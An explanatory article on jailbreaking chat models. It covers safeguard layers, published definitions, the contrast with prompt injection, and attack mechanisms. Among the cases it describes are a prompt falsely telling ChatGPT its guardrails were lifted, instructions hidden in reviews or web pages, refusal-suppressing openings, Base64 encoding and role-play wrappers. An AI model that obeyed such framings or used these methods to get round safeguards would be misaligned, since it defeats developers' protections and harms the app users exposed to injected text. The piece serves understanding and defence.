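# Jailbreaking deployed language models: what the term covers and how it differs from changing a model's weights

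## How a chat model is restricted, and what a user can change

Companies that offer chat models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, restrict what those models will write. A jailbreak usually means an input that gets a model to write something the restrictions were meant to prevent, without changing the model. Some people also use the word for altering the model to remove the restrictions. Knowing where the restrictions are and who can change them helps explain why the two might be treated separately.

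### Weights and context

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The function gives a probability for every token that could come next. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

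The adjustable settings are the weights: learned numbers that fix how the model turns input into output. Kimi K3, a model whose weights the company Moonshot AI publishes for anyone to run and alter (an "open-weight" model), has 2.8 trillion of them. A short notation keeps the parts separate:

p(y | x, θ)

The probability of an answer y, given the context x and the weights θ, is p(y | x, θ). Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product, p(y₁ | x, θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × …, in which each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will therefore probably continue as a refusal.

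Training sets the weights, θ, in stages. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the token that came next a higher probability. The weights come to hold a good deal of grammar, fact and plot. The model at this stage only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. The developer therefore trains it further to act as an assistant, often by having people compare pairs of answers and then shifting the weights towards the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports adversarial training for the company's flagship model, in which the developer trains the model on attempts to get around its refusals.

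When someone types a message, the weights, θ, stay as training left them and only the context, x, changes. The context is all the text the model has before it when it answers, including standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. It can change an answer greatly. If a user asks for replies in rhyming couplets, couplets become probable for the rest of the conversation, but the effect does not carry over to a new one. The weights are the same for every user, even when memory features make it look as if the model has learned something about one of them. Typically, the product has saved notes about that user and put them into the next context.

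On a hosted service, a user can change the input x but has no access to the weights θ. To change θ, the user needs either a copy of the weights or a provider that will train the model further on examples the user chooses (fine-tuning).

### The novel-endings model

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a chat model never to reveal how novels end. It also adds a classifier, a separate automated system that checks text and can block it, and sets it to catch endings. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it is also the provider. A bookshop then builds a reading app on the model, which makes it the app builder.

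The pretraining text included *Jane Eyre* and many essays and school notes about it, so the weights can produce the ending. Safety training leaves that ability in place but makes the model less likely to reveal the ending when the context includes a request for it, and more likely to refuse politely.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is anything a provider or app builder puts in place to stop disallowed output. Safety training is one kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that the system people use also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers besides the model. The Model Spec is the company's public account of how its models should behave.

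**Safety training** is stored in the model's weights. The provider and anyone else with a copy of the weights can change it by training the model again. The user cannot, and neither can the app builder unless the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.

Safety training aims to teach a model which rules can be overridden and which can't. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules above the app builder's instructions and those above the user's. Some rules are hard, and no user or app builder may override them. Many more are defaults. For example, the default policy is against abuse, but a user who asks the model to insult him for fun should generally get his insults. If the developer of the endings model had made its rule a default, a reader who wrote "I've finished the book, you can talk about the ending" would be given the ending without bypassing any restriction. The same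 answer counts as a failure only because the rule is hard.

**The system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the provider or app builder places before the user's messages. The bookshop's might tell the model to help customers choose books without revealing their plots. Because the system prompt is part of the context, the bookshop can rewrite it in a minute. Users cannot edit it, but they add text to the same context and can try to override it. The model ranks the bookshop's instructions above the user's mostly because of training. That training can be very effective. In OpenAI's own tests, in which a user tries to override instructions of higher authority, OpenAI reports that Astra followed those instructions 99.99% of the time. Providers also use the system prompt during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can automatically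 add instructions that steer the reply when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

**Classifiers** run on the provider's servers, and only the provider can change or remove those it has installed there. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes training them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that covers both permitted and restricted content. When a new threat appears, the provider can revise the rules without changing the chat model. The rules on permitted content are meant to limit needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight classifier of this type, explains that a topic such as violence or self-harm covers both harmful and legitimate requests, so the topic alone does not determine whether a request should be restricted. A constitution for the endings classifier would restrict any text that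 reveals how a plot resolves. It would permit reviews, questions about length, and an essay on why Victorian novelists so often ended with a wedding.

An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Either can miss a violation that is only apparent when the message and answer are read together. For example, if a reader asks whether Jane marries Rochester and the model writes "Yes, she does", the answer alone doesn't reveal the ending. To catch such cases, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built an "exchange classifier" for Anthropic, which checks the answer a few tokens at a time together with the question. Testers who attacked the system found 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system with separate input and output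 classifiers. That is less than half the rate, though with only two failures the ratio is uncertain.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the older pair. The version that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for real use reduces this by screening all traffic with a probe that needs little computation and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. The probe reads the model's "activations", the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. OpenAI has a similar system for higher-risk uses of Astra. If the activations suggest that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

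**Account controls and monitoring** apply to people rather than texts, unlike the other safeguards, and are kept in the provider's records. Anthropic issues warnings, closes accounts in severe cases, and summarises many interactions together to find misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also gives some vetted researchers a more permissive configuration. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same model and get different treatment. Anthropic also advises app builders to store an ID with each request and to consider assigning IDs to their users. In the bookshop's case, these IDs would let the provider trace a violation to one customer.

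| Safeguard | Where it resides | User | App builder | Provider | Anyone running their own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Weights (θ) | Cannot change it | Only through a fine-tuning service | Can retrain | Can retrain |
| System prompt | Context (x) | Cannot edit it, but adds text to the same context | Writes it | Can add to it | Writes it or leaves it out |
| Classifiers | Separate software, sometimes reading the model's activations | Cannot change them | Can add its own | Sets and updates them | Runs the model without them, unless they choose to add some |
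| Account controls and monitoring | Provider's records | Cannot change them | Can track its own users | Sets them | Outside their reach |

Publishing a model's weights makes such a difference because, as the last column shows, a person with a copy can rewrite, retrain or omit every safeguard in the table.

### One question on its way through

A customer opens the bookshop's app and types "How does *Jane Eyre* end?" The provider's system confirms that the account is in good standing. The app puts the bookshop's system prompt before the question, and together they make up x.

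A lightweight classifier screens the question and flags it because the customer is asking for an ending. The flag doesn't block the question but sends the exchange to the stronger classifier, which lets it through because the question reveals no plot and the model may well handle it properly. The model then replies, as safety training made probable, that it doesn't reveal endings but would be glad to describe how the book begins. The classifier checks this text as the model writes it and finds no ending. The customer reads the refusal, and the provider's monitoring system keeps a record of the flag.

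In this case the refusal came from the weights, and the classifiers had no visible effect. If the model had started to describe the wedding, the classifier should have cut the answer off. The provider might have reviewed the account if the same customer had asked about the endings of two hundred novels in an afternoon. The customer sees only that the answer doesn't include the ending, and often cannot tell which safeguard was responsible.

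### Why a refusal may not repeat

The refusal was the most likely response to that question, but others were possible. The model's weights make refusal probable in certain contexts, but no line of code halts the model whenever a question concerns an ending. The system draws each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the system always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. The same x and the same θ can therefore produce different answers.

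Suppose the endings model, without its classifier, refuses a certain question 95% of the time. Someone who asks the same question in ten new conversations has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting the ending at least once.

Small models, at least, do behave like this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests, none worded to get around refusals, 20 times each at four temperatures. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of these requests only varied between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen reduced the labels to two, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as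 refusals.

Part of the remainder is measurement error, because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. All four models are small by current standards (7 to 12 billion weights), and Larsen leaves open whether larger models' responses vary as much. Still, stability differed by topic. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, which is about the closest topic in the set to the endings of novels, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Models seem to refuse most consistently on topics where training has most clearly defined what to refuse.

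A model can also refuse reliably in one context and comply reliably in another, so chance is only part of the explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that training can never cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail in a new situation. For example, the endings model might have learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains the word "end", which would look perfect in training but fail on "What happens in the last chapter?"

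Developers therefore report refusal as a rate. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity prompts meant to defeat refusals, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Neither figure describes ordinary traffic, where few people try to bypass refusals. For attackers who keep trying, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, under which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. OpenAI ran that test on the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production. Classifiers reduce the risk further, but they are also trained systems with a threshold, and they miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. Account controls come closest to a complete block, because a closed account gets no answers however its owner words the question.

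## Definitions of a jailbreak, and how it differs from prompt injection

### From Unix to ChatGPT

The word "jailbreak" is older than chat models. On Unix-like operating systems, an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system. FreeBSD, one such system, has a form of this confinement called a jail, and "jailbreak" may have first meant escaping from one. Someone who escaped could read files that the administrator had not meant to share.

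The modern use of "jailbreak" began among iPhone owners in 2007. Apple let the phone run only software that it had approved. Some owners altered the phone's system so that it would run code from anyone, and some of them then installed Cydia, an alternative to Apple's App Store. Owners of Sony's PlayStation Portable did much the same with modified firmware. Apple's updates sometimes undid the jailbreaks, and owners found new ones. Security specialists class this as privilege escalation, in which a user gains powers over a system that someone else had reserved.

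OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Simon Willison's blog series *Prompt injection* includes a post from less than a week later titled "A new AI game: Give me ideas for crimes to do". By February 2023, "jailbreak" had appeared in news headlines about ChatGPT. The borrowed word partly fits, because a company has restricted a product and its users get past the restriction. But jailbreaking an iPhone changes the phone, whereas someone who gets the ending of *Jane Eyre* out of the endings model changes only the context, x, and not the weights, θ.

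The older Unix sense is a closer match. The files outside the jail were already on the disk, much as the ending was already in the weights, and the user finds a way to reach them. Jailbreaking an iPhone is more like downloading an open-weight model and retraining it until it stops refusing, since both make a lasting change to something in the person's possession. So the history gives some support both to the narrow sense of "jailbreak", which excludes changes to the weights, and to the broad sense, which includes them, but it can't settle which is better now.

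### The published definitions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, give the most exact definition. They treat the model as a function, M_a, that takes a prompt and returns a response. The subscript marks the model as "aligned", meaning that it has had safety training. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt, P_harm, that this model would normally refuse, and rewrites it by some transformation T:

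P_j = T(P_harm)

The model's response to the rewritten prompt is R_t = M_a(P_j). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true

where Judge is a yes-or-no test of whether the response fulfils the intent of the original request.

The judge compares the response with P_harm rather than P_j because the rewriting may have changed the prompt so much that a response can answer P_j without answering P_harm. Suppose a reader rewrites "How does *Jane Eyre* end?" as a request for a timeline of the main characters' lives. The model might write a timeline that stops halfway through the book, which is a fair response to P_j but fails as a jailbreak because it doesn't reveal the ending. The attempt would succeed if the timeline continued to Jane's marriage.

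Xu and colleagues leave out attackers who fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its answer ("pre-filling"). They include "white-box" attackers, who use the model's weights to calculate which prompt is likely to work. These attackers don't change the weights, and they send the model only a prompt.

In its classification of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and works only by sending it queries. NIST lists the removal of refusals by further training separately, as "fine-tuning circumvention". Because the definition of a jailbreak depends on the attacker's intent, it includes failed attempts, though most people don't use the word that way. Xu and colleagues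 avoid this by defining the attempt and its success separately.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, uses the broad sense in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry *LLM Jailbreak* (AML.T0054) covers getting a model past its safety behaviour or guardrails "to elicit outputs the model is intended to withhold". An adversary may do this by prompting, or by modifying the weights or safety mechanisms, for example by fine-tuning a model to refuse less or stripping the guardrails from a copy. This breadth makes sense in a catalogue for defenders, who may find a model writing malicious commands and want a list of every possible cause. The drawback is that one entry covers two very different groups of people. Anyone with an account can try a prompt, whereas MITRE limits the other methods to open models and to adversaries who have gained full access.

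The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's inputs "cause the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely". The word "entirely" makes this definition narrow. Most people would call a prompt a jailbreak if it got the endings model to reveal how one novel ends, but it would hardly meet OWASP's definition if the model still protected every other novel.

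IBM and Anthropic define jailbreaking more loosely. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes it as "writing a prompt that convinces" a model "to disregard its safeguards". In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which unblock behaviours the company wants to prevent. Anthropic doesn't explain what it means by "unusual".

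The table compares these definitions on five conditions that people commonly have in mind when they use the word.

| Definition | A restriction exists | Input is the only means | Withheld output results | The user intends it | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, the model normally refuses the request | Yes | Only if the jailbreak succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| NIST | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes, since retraining has its own entry |
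| MITRE | Yes | No | It is the adversary's aim | An adversary does, who need not be the user | Not required |
| OWASP | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied by "attacker" | Implied |
| IBM | Yes | Yes, a prompt | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, prompting | Yes, the behaviour is unblocked | Not stated | Implied |

Every definition requires a jailbreak to get around a restriction, and only MITRE's allows methods other than input to the model. The other differences matter mainly in cases that meet some of the conditions but not others.

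### Disallowed images from an open-ended prompt

In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT users were sharing a prompt that produced odd, funny pictures. Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, found in early May that changing a word or two made ChatGPT draw gore and sexual violence instead. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which relays a BBC report from June, gives the model as GPT-5.4. The prompt didn't specify any subject, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC it was "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction". Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. An early fix was easy to bypass. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the prompt bypassed those too.

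Calling the prompt "innocent-looking" is a little generous. Mindgard's own account, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, confirms that the researchers didn't ask for the subject matter but did tell the model, falsely, that its guardrails had been lifted and that it could generate without restriction. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), they also asked it to "restore" an image and misdescribed the original as extremely graphic, which strongly hinted at the kind of picture to draw.

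With those details, the case meets all five conditions. OpenAI's policies forbid sexual violence, and InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) adds that the company's guidelines rule out erotica and extreme gore except in contexts such as education, history, art and news. Mindgard deliberately used only input to get images that the safeguards should have stopped, and it did not change the weights. The prompt therefore seems to be a jailbreak, even though Mindgard never named the disallowed content.

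The formal definition fits this case less well, because the researchers didn't start with a request that ChatGPT had refused (P_harm) and then disguise it. An analyst could construct a P_harm afterwards by describing the finished picture and asking whether ChatGPT would have drawn it on request, but T would then no longer describe anything the attacker did. It would be simpler for the judge to compare the output with the developer's policy instead of with a request. Such cases aren't rare enough to ignore. InternetUA also reports that Mindgard had earlier got Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce erotica, malicious code and instructions for explosives without directly asking for any of them, partly by flattering it.

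Suppose someone receives the altered prompt from a friend, pastes it in hoping for a funny picture, and gets a crime scene. The x, the θ and the image could all be the same as in Mindgard's test, with only the intention missing. NIST's definition would exclude this case, while Anthropic's, as worded, would not. The two events are the same fault to the engineers who have to repair the safeguard, but very different to whoever decides whether to suspend the account. The prompt can reasonably be called a jailbreak even though this user didn't set out to jailbreak anything.

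The same prompt raised a different difficulty when Mindgard tried it on Grok, SpaceXAI's chat model. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. However, SpaceXAI's terms of service warn that users who choose certain features, or who write suggestively or coarsely, may get sexual situations or violence. If SpaceXAI allows such images, the prompt defeated no restriction, and the word "jailbreak" in the headline is wrong.

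The terms don't quite establish that, because a company can warn customers about an output without approving of it. The prompt that Axios reviewed also never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, so it isn't clear that the warning applied. Mindgard reported the problem to the developer's safety address on June 12 and lists only an automated response. Whether the prompt was a jailbreak depends on what SpaceXAI meant Grok to withhold, so the same words could be a jailbreak on ChatGPT and an ordinary request on Grok. Outsiders can't easily find out what SpaceXAI intended.

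### A plain question that gets an answer

Suppose a reader asks the endings model, "How does *Jane Eyre* end?" The model refuses this question 95% of the time, but this time it tells her. The case meets all five conditions: there was a restriction, she sent only text, she got the withheld output, she wanted it, and the weights didn't change. Even so, few people would call this a jailbreak, because she only asked a question.

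The five conditions must therefore leave something out. One repair is to read the fourth more strictly, so that the user has to intend to get around the restriction and not just to get the answer. The label would then depend heavily on the user's state of mind, which nobody can observe. If two users typed the same question, only the one who knew about the restriction and tried anyway would be jailbreaking.

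Xu and colleagues' definition works better because it compares two prompts. The model normally refuses P_harm but answers the reworded version, T(P_harm), so the rewording made the difference. Anthropic's phrase "unusual ways of prompting" expresses roughly the same idea without the notation. Under either definition, a reader who asks a plain question hasn't jailbroken the model.

Because answers vary from run to run, "normally refuses" has to refer to a rate. If the endings model refuses the plain question 95% of the time and the timeline version only 10% of the time, the timeline caused the difference. A harder case is a reader who repeats the plain question in new conversations until one of them gives her the ending. She is trying to get past a refusal without changing a word, and the formula allows a T that leaves the prompt as it was. Xu and colleagues also list "shuffle-based" attacks,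 in which the attacker only reorders pieces of the text or adds separators and extra spaces. If those count, there is little difference between rewriting a prompt and repeating it, and people could reasonably disagree about whether her repetition is a jailbreak.

If a model never refuses a kind of request its developer meant it to refuse, there is no refusal to get round, and the fault is a gap in the safeguard. Suppose the developer meant its rule against revealing endings to cover novellas, but none of the training examples mentioned one, and the model reveals the ending of every novella to anyone who asks. The developer would want to hear about this, but reporting it as a jailbreak would send the engineers looking for a trick that doesn't exist.

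### A trick that fools only the classifier

Suppose the endings model refuses only questions that contain the word "end", and a reader asks about the last chapter. The model would answer her, so only a separate classifier can block the answer. If she gets the answer by requesting it in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise, the trick has worked on the classifier rather than the model.

This is a jailbreak under Anthropic's definition, because Anthropic counts classifiers among its safeguards. MITRE's definition probably covers it too, because it mentions guardrails. The case fits less well with IBM's and OWASP's descriptions of a model that disregards its own safeguards or protocols, since the reader didn't change this model's willingness to answer. Xu and colleagues' definition includes the case if M_a stands for the whole deployed system with its filters, but not if M_a is the model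 alone, because that model doesn't normally refuse the question. NIST's wording supports either reading, since its glossary refers to restrictions on outputs, which would include an output classifier, but its chapter on these attacks describes their goal as compromising a "model-level safety defense".

It is practical to count attacks that get past a classifier as jailbreaks, because a user usually can't tell whether the model or a classifier refused her, and a successful attack produces the restricted output in either case. If the word applied only when the model's own training had failed, nobody outside the company could use it with confidence. Classifiers also enforce many of the restrictions in some current products. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. A definition that ignored attacks on them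 would miss much of what security researchers are looking for.

But a classifier also blocks things the developer doesn't object to. Anthropic knowingly set Fable 5's classifiers to stop some benign requests, as a margin of safety. In the bookshop, the endings classifier might wrongly stop an essay on why Victorian novelists so often ended with a wedding, a subject its rules permit. If a student rewords her request and gets the essay, she has bypassed a safeguard but obtained nothing the developer wanted to withhold. Anthropic's definition refers to behaviours that the company seeks to prevent, so on a natural reading she hasn't jailbroken anything. "Withheld output", in the third condition, is best taken to mean what the safeguards are meant to stop, not everything they block.

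### Getting a model to reveal its system prompt

People often use "jailbreak" to mean getting a chat product to print its system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges this use, putting the word in quotation marks, but doesn't adopt it. It doesn't consider disclosing Claude's system prompt a cybersecurity risk, doesn't try to prevent it, and publishes the prompts itself. Getting Claude to print its system prompt therefore doesn't meet the first condition for a jailbreak, because there is no restriction against it.

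Other companies do want their prompts to stay private. NIST notes that people can regard prompts as commercial secrets, and cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of them for certain combinations of model and dataset. NIST calls this "prompt extraction" and classes the extraction of system prompts as an attack on privacy, whereas it discusses jailbreaks as a way to enable misuse. The endings model needs what training put into θ to reveal the ending of *Jane Eyre*, but it only has to copy part of x to reveal the system prompt.

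A jailbreak can lead to the disclosure of system information, or result from it. According to MITRE, an adversary may jailbreak a model and then have it disclose information about the system. Mindgard reports that Grok gave unrequested guidance on dangerous and illegal activities after a researcher extracted its system prompt.

Suppose a bookshop's system prompt tells the model to recommend overstocked hardbacks and to keep that instruction secret, and a customer tricks the model into printing the whole prompt. She has deliberately defeated a restriction using only input, so this could reasonably be called a jailbreak. "Prompt extraction" is more informative because it specifies what she obtained. If the bookshop had never asked for secrecy and she had just asked the model for its instructions, neither term would fit well.

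### Where prompt injection differs

In a prompt injection, a model follows untrusted text in its context as if it were an instruction from someone with authority. A Twitter user suggested the name in May 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Willison popularised it that September, writing the day after Riley Goodside posted examples of such attacks on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A vulnerable website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command that the programmer wrote, so the visitor can type text that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no such separation, since the system prompt, the user's message and any documents all share one context. In a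 2025 talk, Willison traced the problem to "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input".

Willison (2024) complained in a March post that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the two definitions he wanted to keep separate. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. Jailbreaking covers attacks that "attempt to subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves". Willison adds that an attack is not prompt injection unless it joins trusted and untrusted text.

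Four things that could happen to the endings model show how the two overlap.

| What happens | Who attacks | Whose rule breaks | Where the text enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own site, with no system prompt, a reader rewords her question and gets the ending of *Jane Eyre* | The user | The developer's | The user's message |
| In the bookshop's app, a customer overrides the instruction to discuss only books and gets a recipe for plum cake | The user | The bookshop's | The user's message, after the bookshop's system prompt |
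| A customer asks for a summary of online reviews, and a line that a rival shop hid in one of them makes the model recommend the rival | The rival shop | The bookshop's | A review |
| A line that a prankster hid in a review makes the model reveal the ending to a customer who hasn't read the book | The prankster | The developer's | A review |

The reader on the developer's site has jailbroken the model without any injection, because the only text in the context is her own. The rival's review is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't prevent the model from recommending a shop. People disagree about how to classify the plum cake and the prankster's spoiler.

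Willison's distinction matters in practice because a reader who jailbreaks the endings model gets what she wanted, while the user in a prompt injection may be the victim, even if she only asked for a summary. An injection can do more harm when the model can act as well as write. Willison describes a 2024 demonstration in which Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, attacked Claude Computer Use, a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. He used a web page with text asking the computer to download a file and launch it. Downloading a file isn't forbidden, so even a model that refused every forbidden request could be open to this attack.

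The remedies differ as well. Willison warns app builders against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A bookshop can follow that advice however well the model refuses, for example by blocking the part of the app that reads reviews from seeing customers' orders. That restriction would not stop a determined reader from getting the model to reveal an ending. A bookshop that thought injection was just another word for jailbreaking might well assume that the model's developer was handling it.

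Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until he followed a conversation on X. According to Learn Prompting's summary of the exchange in *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Goodside had presented an attack that used invisible text, a user named Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison answered with his distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking.

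OWASP defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's responses through specific inputs, which can include bypassing safety measures. By that definition, every jailbreak carried out by input is a prompt injection, a view that Schulhoff gave up. SC Media, a security trade publication, repeats OWASP's classification. It has some appeal for a security team with a list of entry points to watch, because hostile text comes in through the same context whatever it is meant to achieve.

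Willison's test also covers more cases than he seems to want. Nearly every commercial chat product puts a system prompt before the user's words, so a jailbreak typed into the bookshop's app does join untrusted text to trusted text. But the reworded question about *Jane Eyre* might work just as well without the bookshop's system prompt, since the rule it defeats is in the weights, whereas the plum cake attack would have nothing to override without one. A more accurate test would be whether the attack depends on the joining, rather than whether any joining took place. OWASP's definition uses neither test, and it is so wide that the term "prompt injection" no longer indicates whether a third party was involved.

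IBM agrees with Willison that jailbreaking and prompt injection are different techniques, and adds that each can help the other. But the two would classify IBM's own example differently. IBM imagines a translation app whose system prompt includes an instruction not to translate profanity. It treats this instruction as a safeguard, so a user who gets around it has jailbroken the model. Under Willison's definitions, the same act is a prompt injection, because the rule belongs to the application and isn't built into the model. The same disagreement applies to the customer with the plum cake recipe. Since a system prompt can be a safeguard, there seems to be no harm in calling what she did both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

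Under NIST's scheme, one message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, because the scheme sorts attacks separately by how the text gets in and by what the attacker is after. In a "direct prompt injection", the user adds instructions to others that carry more trust. In an "indirect" one, the instructions arrive through something the attacker controls and the model reads, such as a web page. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack with a particular goal. This arrangement is probably the most workable, although NIST departs from it in its pages on defences, where it uses "direct prompt injection" for direct prompting attacks in general.

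It also gives an awkward result for the prankster's spoiler. NIST requires the attacker in a jailbreak to be the system's main user, so the hidden line in the review isn't a jailbreak, though it would be if the customer had typed the same line herself. IBM says someone can use a prompt injection to jailbreak a model, which describes the event more naturally. The model still produced what its safeguards were meant to withhold, and its weights didn't change. The prankster intended this and the customer didn't, so the fourth condition should probably refer to whoever wrote the input, even if someone else reads the answer.

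## Role-play framings, persona prompts and encoded instructions

A reworded request is a jailbreak if the model normally refuses the plain version but answers the reworded one, even though the user wants the same information from both. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of this, competing objectives and safety training that doesn't cover everything the model can do. Later researchers still use these causes to sort jailbreaks.

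### Two proposed causes

Developers train chat models to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. Suppose a reader asks the endings model how *Jane Eyre* ends and asks it to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, so the model will probably write it. A refusal then becomes an unlikely continuation, because people in the pretraining text who agree warmly rarely decline in the next sentence.

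When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. They also tried a list of style rules that banned the usual refusal phrases, and this worked on many requests. When they reversed the rules to invite apologies, no test prompt produced restricted behaviour.

They called the other cause "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that safety training didn't cover. Their main example was Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests written in it. A model can then understand such a request but fail to refuse it.

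Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 they had adapted from the developers' own safety tests. Developers have since replaced both models. The result is some evidence that the two ideas explain why jailbreaks work, though a mistaken theory can also suggest attacks that work. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because competing objectives come from what developers train for and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to miss.

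*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an exploratory test of whether a model's activations still represent a request as harmful after an attacker disguises it. They did when the disguise was role-play or a change of tense, but not when it was an encoding the model couldn't decode. This roughly matches the two causes. However, a model that can't decode a request can't answer it either, so the result is little evidence about encodings that work as jailbreaks. The findings for particular techniques also didn't carry over from one model to another. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks act at several stages of a model's processing rather than through a single loophole.

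### Fiction as a frame

A fictional frame presents an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give as part of a story. Suppose a novelist writing about a book club asks the endings model for a scene in which one member spoils *Jane Eyre* for another. A second user, who only wants the ending, asks for a story in which a librarian recounts the last chapter to a visitor, in full and in order.

The novelist wants the scene, while the other user wants only what the librarian says. The provider can't observe this difference in purpose, and the two could easily send the same words.

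Another way to separate them is to ask whether the output would be usable outside the fiction. A thriller can show a character picking a lock without teaching readers how to do it. If the passage accurately describes the tools and movements, a reader can ignore the character and follow the instructions. Anyone with the text can apply this test. It also explains why a novelist can usually get what she needs without the withheld part, since the book-club scene works just as well if someone interrupts the spoiler halfway.

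The test is less helpful when the withheld material is short. One line of dialogue can give away the ending of *Jane Eyre*, and it is as usable inside a story as outside. If the endings model writes that line for the novelist, its safeguard has failed, even though she wasn't trying to defeat it. So it seems better to judge the safeguard by whether the output is usable, and to consider the user's purpose when deciding how to treat them.

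Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took role-play prompts apart to see which pieces did the work. They wrote four "wrappers" to go round a harmful request, each with a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tried these on four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion weights. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. With one, they refused between 0 and 10.4% on average. (For three of the models, the wrapped version also dropped a one-line system prompt, so the wrapper may not deserve all the credit.)

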